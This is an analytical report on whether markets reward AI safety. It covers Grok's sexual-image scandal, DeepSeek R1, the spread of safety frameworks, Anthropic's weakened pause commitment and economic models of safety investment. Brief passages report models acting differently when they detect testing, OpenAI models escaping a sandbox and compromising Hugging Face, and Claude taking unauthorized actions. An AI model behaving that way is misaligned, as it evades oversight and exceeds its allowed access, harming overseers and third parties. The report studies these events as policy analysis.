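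A rough calculation suggests that the images could cost more in legal claims than in lost subscriptions. If one in 20 of Grok's 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers cancelled over the images, which is more than any published figure suggests, xAI would lose about $34 million a year at the standard price of $30 a month. Even if only a tenth of SpaceX's reserve was for the images, the expected legal cost would be $53 million. That cost would be lower if courts dismissed the claims and higher if Ofcom or the Commission imposed a large fine.

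## Why might a market reward some kinds of safety and ignore others?

Customers have the most reason to pay for safety when an unsafe product would hurt them and they can see the danger. They have less reason when it would hurt someone else, and almost none when it slightly raises the risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. This would explain why businesses pay to keep control of their data but show little sign of paying for safeguards that protect strangers.

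### Who bears the harm, and who can see it

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and a safeguard would cost $2 per user per year, or $20 million a year in total. Whether the market rewards that spending depends heavily on who benefits from the safeguard.

| What the safeguard prevents | Who bears the harm | What a buyer can see | Benefit to each user | Benefit to other people, per user |
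|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and leaked data | Mostly the user | Some errors, but few leaks | $4 | $0 |
| Fake sexual images | The people pictured | Cases that reach the news | $0 | $6 |
| A rare catastrophe | Almost everyone | Nothing until it happens | About 1 cent | $10 |

The last row assumes that the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. This reduction is worth $100 million a year to the world, or $10 per user of the chatbot. But the benefit is spread over about 8 billion people, so each user's own share is about a cent.

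Each safeguard in the table is worth more than it costs, but users who thought only of themselves would pay only for protection against wrong answers and leaks.

Most people care somewhat about others. In this example, a user who values preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at 33 cents or more would pay for the image safeguard. A safeguard against catastrophe is harder to sell, even to generous users, because someone who wants to build a weapon can switch to a rival model that lacks it. The safeguard may then prevent much less than $10 of harm per user.

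Some buyers would also pay to avoid a safeguard. People who wanted to use Grok to undress strangers in images were worse off when xAI restricted the tool, so their benefit in the second column from the right was negative.

When an attacker hijacks a company's AI agent, the company may lose its own passwords and files, but when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime, the victim is usually a stranger. Buyers should therefore pay more for resistance to hijacking than for resistance to jailbreaks, even if developers use similar training to achieve both.

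### Harm to other people

A harm that falls on people other than the buyer and seller is called an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses fake intimate images as an example. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, arrive late, or are hard to trace to a source.

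Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. *Unmitigated?*, a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the software and information company Wolters Kluwer warning that some vendors may "cut corners" (*Unmitigated?*, 2026) to stay competitive, though a company that markets itself as responsible benefits from giving such a warning.

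Courts can make a company bear the cost of an externality by ordering it to compensate victims. As Bengio and colleagues point out, this is difficult with AI because the developer, the company that built the application and the user may all share responsibility. Outsiders also seldom know enough about a developer's precautions to trace a harm to a particular decision.

Compensation works even less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, pointed out that after human extinction, nobody would be left to hold a developer liable. The expert described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

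Customers also cannot learn from a catastrophe as they do from ordinary failures. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that a public database already lists more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Buyers can avoid products that appear in it often, but after an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, they could not switch to a safer product.

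If market pressure to prevent harm is weakest for catastrophes, even careful companies will probably be least prepared for them. The summer 2025 AI Safety Index grades, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, are consistent with this. No company scored above a D for its plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got the D, while xAI and DeepSeek got Fs. The low grades may also reflect how hard the problem is, since nobody yet knows how to control such a system reliably.

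### When buyers cannot check quality

Even when a failure would hurt the buyer, the market can reward safety only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can go wrong when they cannot. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

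The same could happen with AI. Suppose a careful assistant costs $16 a month to supply and buyers would pay $20 for it, while a careless one costs $8 and buyers would pay $10. If half the assistants on sale are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $15. The companies selling careful assistants lose a dollar on every sale and leave. Buyers then realise that only careless assistants remain, and the price falls to $10. The market now creates less value, because a careful assistant is worth $4 more to buyers than it costs to supply, and a careless one only $2 more.

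Careful sellers can sometimes prevent this by offering a guarantee, which costs a careless seller more to honour. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all promised to cover certain legal costs if someone sues their business customers over copyright in an AI's output. That risk falls on the customer, whereas a guarantee against harm to strangers would give the customer much less reason to choose the supplier that offers it.

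Publishing test results is another solution. In theory, once careful companies publish, buyers can assume the worst about a company that does not, and it loses sales. Yet xAI and DeepSeek do not seem to have suffered much for not publishing results for Grok 4 and R1. The theory requires buyers to notice when results are missing, but few buyers notice.

AI also differs from used cars because the seller may not know the quality either. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave in use, and that some models perform differently when they detect that they are being tested. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well as before on standard tests, so an honest developer could have misled its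 customers by publishing those scores.

Akerlof's theory predicts that careful companies leave the market, but Anthropic has grown enormously, probably because its customers also want good code and can see how well Claude writes it. Profits from coding can pay for safety work that customers cannot see. But the amount of safety work then depends on what the company's leaders want, and a rival with an equally good coding model can skip that work.

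### An industry where customers did respond

Restaurants show what can happen when the harm falls on the customer and everyone can see the risk. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade for hygiene in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens before, but few diners knew the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, examines the change. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. A restaurant with a C therefore earned about 6% less than it would have with an A. Hygiene scores also improved across the county, as expected from the race to the top.

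A penalty of 6% can be enough to change a company's decision. If xAI lost 6% of its SuperGrok subscribers, its revenue would fall by roughly $41 million a year, enough to cover most of the cost of 100 more safety staff.

The effect on health is much less certain. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, but a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader did not support this estimate. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Customers may have rewarded better grades without becoming any safer. AI developers could likewise improve their published safety scores more than they improve the safety of their models.

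Even with better labels, the comparison to restaurant grades would also be limited, because a diner who ignores a C risks getting ill, while most people who ignore a chatbot's jailbreak rate risk nothing themselves.

### One provider and several competing clients

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as an airline's website. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing client firms. For example, the clients could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The clients bear the fines or reputational damage from such accidents.

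The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each client negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order, because each company anticipates what will happen later. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

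*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β.

Here *n* is the total amount of useful safety data that the provider and the client contribute to the client's product. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, *b* sets how expensive accidents are when training falls short, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The example below uses *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.40 and β = 0.5.

| Safety data (*n*) | Cost of imperfect training | Total cost (*c*) | Value of cutting *c* by 1 at which a client stops here |
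|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 320 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2,560 |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the cost of imperfect training, so safety becomes steadily more expensive to improve. The last column gives the value of lower costs in units of safety data. A client stops at 16 units if cutting *c* by 1 would earn it enough extra profit to buy 320 units. It would buy 64 only if the same cut were worth eight times as much.

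Only accidents that the client pays for count towards *b*. If victims could recover just a tenth of their losses, *b* would fall from 0.40 to 0.04, and the client that had stopped at 16 units would stop at about 3.4, even though the accidents would be just as harmful. Raising fines has the opposite effect, and Tsoy suggests it as one way a regulator could increase investment in safety.

Clients may invest more in safety data than is best for their industry, because a client that reduces its accident costs can also take customers from its rivals. Suppose five clients sell fairly similar products, rated 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). By Tsoy's formulas, for every $3.67 of profit a client gains from lower costs, its four rivals together lose $2.67. The industry gains only $1, but the client invests based on its own $3.67 gain. With β = 0.5, it aims for about 2.4 times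 as much safety data as would maximise the industry's joint profit.

Competition makes the clients safer than they would be if they cooperated, which supports the case for a race to the top. They aim for more safety data than is best for the companies' profits, but that may still be less than society needs. But more competition doesn't always help. As the number of clients grows, each one sells less and gains less from cutting its costs, so it aims for less safety data.

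The provider's investment helps every client at once, but the provider benefits only through higher fees, and each client keeps part of the gain when negotiating those fees. The provider may therefore invest too little. The clients would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so nobody arranges this.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider and each client have equal bargaining power, and 100 units of the provider's data are as useful to a client as 10 of the client's own. If clients pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. Charging by the token, as developers usually do with businesses, reduces that share to about an eighth in the five-client example. A per-token charge raises the client's costs and loses it sales to rivals, so it hurts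 the client more than it helps the provider.

The provider may invest more in safety than is best for the industry if its clients do no safety training of their own, because it can charge each client for an advantage over that client's rivals.

The model also helps explain what happened with R1. Tsoy finds that total investment in safety is generally lower when clients use an open-weight model instead of the provider's, because they no longer benefit from the provider's safety work. Each client must do its own or rely on a host such as Microsoft to add a filter.

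Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and direct damage to the provider's reputation, the two considerations that matter most in the debate about Anthropic. It covers only frequent, small accidents, and it treats the provider's reputation as unaffected by them, whereas newspapers blamed xAI by name for what Grok did. Adding reputational losses would give the provider another reason to invest in safety. Making the provider legally liable might not, if the law only moved existing liability from the clients to the provider, because the provider would raise its fees by the same amount and nobody's investment would change.

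Another assumption is that safety training never makes a model less useful. This is reasonable for an agent trained not to delete files by mistake, but not for an image generator whose users want the content its safeguards block.

### A newcomer under less scrutiny

*Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) models how new companies enter a market when safety and performance conflict. An established company and a newcomer each have a stock of training examples, and they label some with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. Each company wants the best possible performance, but it suffers a scandal if its model is too unsafe. The established company has to be safer to avoid a scandal, because it has more users to discover its failures and because some laws are stricter for developers of the largest models.

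The newcomer can therefore devote more of its data to performance. Even if the established company had unlimited data, its model would still fall short of the best possible performance, because part of its training pulls towards safer answers. With unlimited data, the shortfall is

loss = (1 − α)² × *L*,

where α is the proportion of examples labelled for performance and *L* measures how strongly the two goals conflict. A newcomer that ignores safety has no such permanent loss. Its error comes only from having limited data, and shrinks in proportion to *N*^−ν as its number of examples, *N*, grows. It can enter the market once its error is no larger than the established company's loss.

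The effect can be very large. Jagadeesan and colleagues use ν = 0.34, an estimate from real language models. If scrutiny forces the established company to label 30% of its data for safety instead of 20%, its loss rises from 0.04*L* to 0.09*L*. The amount of data the newcomer needs then falls to about one eleventh:

(0.09 / 0.04)^(1/0.34) ≈ 11

When the established company's data is limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. If it has little, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In a middle range, the amount the newcomer needs grows with the 0.75 power of the established company's data, so if the established company has 16 times as much data as before, the newcomer needs only eight times as much. Beyond that range, more data gives the established company almost no further protection.

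The newcomer's advantage disappears as it comes under similar scrutiny. Each time the performance gap created by unequal scrutiny halves, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data at first, and later about 15 times as much. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that lighter scrutiny of small companies could encourage competition but cause a "race to the bottom for safety". Their model does not show whether a careless newcomer survives after it grows.

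### Do DeepSeek and xAI fit?

*Safety vs. Performance* introduced the model in September 2024, four months before R1 came out, so the model could not have been designed to fit DeepSeek's success.

DeepSeek fits the theory that a developer will put performance first when a safety failure would do it little harm. Few people outside China were watching the company when it trained R1, and the model was strong at reasoning but weak against jailbreaks.

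The specific prediction about data is harder to confirm. DeepSeek reported training V3, on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta reported using slightly more than 15 trillion for its Llama 3.1 models, so DeepSeek had nearly as much training data as that established rival. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable figures.

The model also leaves out price, which was one of R1's main attractions. Researchers and governments were examining DeepSeek within days of its rise, so it did not benefit from obscurity for long. It still kept many of its users, which suggests that scrutiny does little commercial damage unless customers care about the findings.

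xAI fits poorly. It was a new company, but with Musk as its owner it was never obscure, and with X's posts to train on and billions of dollars to spend, it did not need lighter scrutiny to make up for a lack of resources. Being part of X even brought extra regulation, because the EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The assumption that safety and performance conflict fits xAI best. For users who wanted sexualised images, a safer Grok was a worse product. But Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that a company stops short of the point where a scandal would damage it, and xAI went well beyond what would ordinarily count as a scandal while its share of users rose. Either the threshold was much higher than most people would have guessed, or bad publicity does not reduce demand in the way they assume.

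Anthropic is a third test, with the opposite result. It was a small newcomer in 2022, and lighter scrutiny gave it the same opportunity to put performance first, but its founders chose not to and delayed the first version of Claude.

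## Have rivals followed the safety leader, or has the leader moved towards them?

Both have happened. Most of Anthropic's main rivals have adopted safety frameworks like its own, although, judging by the dates, governments seem to have influenced them more than customers did. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, arguing that less careful developers might otherwise overtake it. Several companies' frameworks also allow them to lower their safeguards if another developer releases a model carelessly.

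### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit, lists 13 organisations that had a framework by October 2025. DeepSeek is not among them.

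| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Government event near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit, four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, the same month |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | 17 and 23 | Paris summit; new EU duties in August |
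| Shanghai AI Lab | July 2025 | 22 | World AI conference in Shanghai |
| DeepSeek | None by October 2025 | – | – |

The safety frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in February 2025 are the easiest to explain, because the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul had promised to publish one before the Paris summit. The four companies sell different products to different customers, so buyers or job applicants are unlikely to have persuaded them all in the same month.

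Anthropic still deserves some credit, because the Seoul commitments resemble its 2023 policy. Signatories agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic therefore influenced its rivals partly through governments. However, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu signed at Seoul, but neither appeared on GovAI's list 17 months later.

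OpenAI's adoption of a safety policy best fits the idea of a race to the top, because OpenAI competed with Anthropic for researchers and acted quickly. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of such policies and promoted it to developers in 2023. The British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, and OpenAI announced days before the summit that it was writing a new one. All three could have contributed. Pressure from customers is the least likely cause, because few of them had heard of safety frameworks.

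xAI promised in February 2025 to finish its framework within three months, and missed that deadline. It published the final version on 20 August, the date on Grok 4's late model card. By then the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had been in force for 18 days, and xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework. Criticism of Grok in July may have helped too, but the law is the more likely reason.

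Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute that barely competes with Anthropic for customers, so lost sales cannot explain its framework.

### What the frameworks require

The companies' safety frameworks differ considerably in strictness. Anthropic's original policy set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that had to be ready before a model reached each one. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred the release of any model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version listed abilities to watch for, but the company had until early 2025 to put it into effect.

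Meta treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model", in a passage that Williams and colleagues quote. Few models are likely to meet this condition. If Meta's model and a rival's could each help someone make the same weapon, neither would be critical under a literal reading of the condition, because the attacker could use the other.

xAI chose numerical limits, which outsiders can check more easily than a promise of "adequate" safeguards. One of them, however, lets xAI release a model as long as it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they do not believe when under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI has matched Anthropic in having a framework, but hardly in what the framework asks for.

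### System cards and disclosure laws

Anthropic was not the first company to publish system cards. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI released a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published a comparable document for Claude 2. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. xAI, which Musk had just launched, was not among them.

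These promises were easy to break, as Google's and OpenAI's late cards in 2025 showed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned much of the voluntary practice into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to write a framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They send the full documents to regulators but do not have to publish them.

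There is good evidence that voluntary frameworks helped bring about these laws. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, credits the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York then made law. This is probably the most important way Anthropic has influenced developers that would not have copied it voluntarily.

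But the laws would have missed R1, because they apply mainly to models trained with a very large amount of computing. A standard estimate multiplies the parameters a model uses at a time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For V3, R1's base model, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as R1's base model took. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, three times the base model's total, although it can also designate smaller models. R1's extra training would not have brought it up to either threshold. A developer could therefore repeat DeepSeek's January 2025 release, with no safety results, without breaking California's disclosure rules. It would not break the EU's rules for the riskiest models either, unless the EU had designated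 the model.

Penalties are also small for the companies that SB 53 does cover. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and SpaceX's AI business took in that much about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Steven Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" after leaving the company (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Adler accepts that competition can make some products safer. When customers complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and rivals with the same fault have to keep up.

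Adler objects that putting pressure on developers to be safer does not ensure that all of them act safely. He calls this the "adoption problem", because every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough. He cites Meta's 17-month delay as an example of how slowly the race can work even when a practice does spread. He concludes that the race needs to be backed by a legal minimum standard, and notes that Anthropic has not claimed the race is sufficient, although press coverage sometimes implies it.

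High average adoption of safeguards may not be enough. Suppose nine developers could each cause a catastrophe, and competition gives each one a 90% chance of adopting adequate safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine do so is about 39% (0.9⁹). Real decisions are not independent because companies imitate one another, but they can copy weak safeguards as well as strong ones.

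Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that less careful companies can also lead others to lower their standards. In his example, one company tests a model for six months while its rival tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses market share and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores wants the law to require certain precautions so that no company gains by skipping them.

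Anthropic's best reply is that the race to the top was never supposed to bring in every developer by itself. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei claims only that overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and proposes legislation to deal with it.

Amodei also gives customers a minor role in his account of the pressure. In that account, as in his interpretability story, the pressure comes mainly from recruits, who tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. He adds only that "sometimes" something similar happens with customers or the media. If he is right, we can learn little about pressure from recruiting by looking at DeepSeek's and Grok's sales. But his evidence is his own experience of recruiting.

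### Embedded evaluators and training pauses

OpenAI recently matched a pledge by Anthropic within weeks, at least on paper. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors.

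Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors do not get employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord on advanced AI and did not mention the pledge, so the accord may have mattered more than the wish to match Anthropic. But no law forced OpenAI to act, and there is no sign that customers had demanded the agreements.

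Accidents did more than the safety leader's example to bring about the training pauses of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August all the frontier companies had joined a letter calling for "pacing". Between June and August, every major developer reported cyber incidents. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and compromised parts of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

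OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic may have stopped before OpenAI rather than followed it, since Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July.

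On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails the same day, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI also said that another pause, in September, had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Its managers evidently did not think that customers had rewarded the company enough to make up for the delay.

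Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay to its next AI model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Some critics think Anthropic has led the industry in the wrong direction. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they believe it has pushed its rivals closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that its lead also accelerates the field. If rivals speed up to keep pace with Claude, the net effect could be harmful even if they copy every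 safeguard.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If it could not prepare the required safeguards in time, it would pause. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
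|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Pause training and release | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic would protect against it at higher levels of ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Models that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No such commitment at this level |
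| Overall risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also began publishing a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them, so early success could also mean that a goal was too easy.

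Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. The larger change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it planned strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up.

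Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, sets out the commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
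- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with one careful rival and one careless one. Because of the word "every", one careless developer at the frontier can release Anthropic from its duty to match the careful ones. DeepSeek probably could not have done this in 2026, since US government testers put its V4 model about eight months behind the best American models, but a better-funded company with weak safeguards might.

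An April 2026 revision made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to delay when the policy does not require it. The company postponed its next model in November to improve security and alignment, and did not say that either commitment had forced it to.

### Jared Kaplan's reason and the critics' answer

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic develops this argument in the policy, saying that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

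Anthropic added in the July version that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for a careless leader in the future, and did not blame the change on DeepSeek, xAI or any other specific company.

Critics answer that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Max Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

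Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They argued that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas Anthropic reporting that the risk is too high and carrying on would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They eventually took a more positive view, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought it better to be honest about that.

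Kaplan's reason is partly sound, because one company's pause does little good if an equally capable rival carries on. But it is also a reason not to rely on the race to the top. If the safety leader can't reasonably keep its strictest promise until its rivals make the same one, its example alone will not lead them to make it. Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was doing too little. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer that criticism.

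### How one careless release could lower everyone's safeguards

At least six companies had frameworks in October 2025 that took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The clauses about competitors are based on marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can already get the same help from another.

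OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is one of the most explicit. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

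Staying more protective than another developer is a weak limit when that developer is very careless. Suppose three companies block 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. All three could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the newcomer, so only the judgement about overall risk would stop them.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make that judgement well. They would have to measure the abilities of a rival's model, though they struggle to measure those of their own, and assess safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Even if they got both right, lowering their own safeguards could still add to the danger. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to run, or may be able to do more with both models than with either alone.

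Accidents weaken the argument further, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose that without a certain safeguard, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each month. A careless company with 30 million users would harm about 300 people a month. If a company with a billion users dropped the same safeguard because its rival lacked it, it would harm another 10,000 a month.

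Small changes can also add up. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in overall risk, the total rises by about 63%. Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Open-weight releases such as R1 could have a particularly lasting effect. Microsoft's framework compares the help a model gives to the help people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a dangerous open-weight model remains part of the comparison for every later model.

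### Did anyone cite DeepSeek or xAI?

OpenAI changed its release plans in response to DeepSeek. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Altman praised the model on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Days later he said that OpenAI had decided to show users more of its models' reasoning because of R1. He did not say that OpenAI would drop any safety tests, but earlier releases leave less time for testing.

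OpenAI's record in the following weeks was mixed. It released its o3-mini model on 31 January with a system card. It released Deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, on 2 February, but didn't publish the system card until 25 February. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the tests attributed this to competition. DeepSeek was only one of several competitors, so how much it contributed to the shorter testing time is unclear.

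The clauses about rivals are weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence. Google DeepMind added its clause two weeks after R1's release and OpenAI added one within three months, but neither clause mentions DeepSeek. Anthropic had broadened its clause in October 2024, before R1 was released.

DeepSeek's success also seems to have pushed OpenAI towards open-weight models. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on the issue. But OpenAI did not copy DeepSeek's approach to safety. It delayed its open-weight model in July to run more safety tests. Before releasing it in August, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see how much harm an attacker could do with it.

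No major developer seems to have named xAI as a reason for weakening a safeguard or bringing a release forward.
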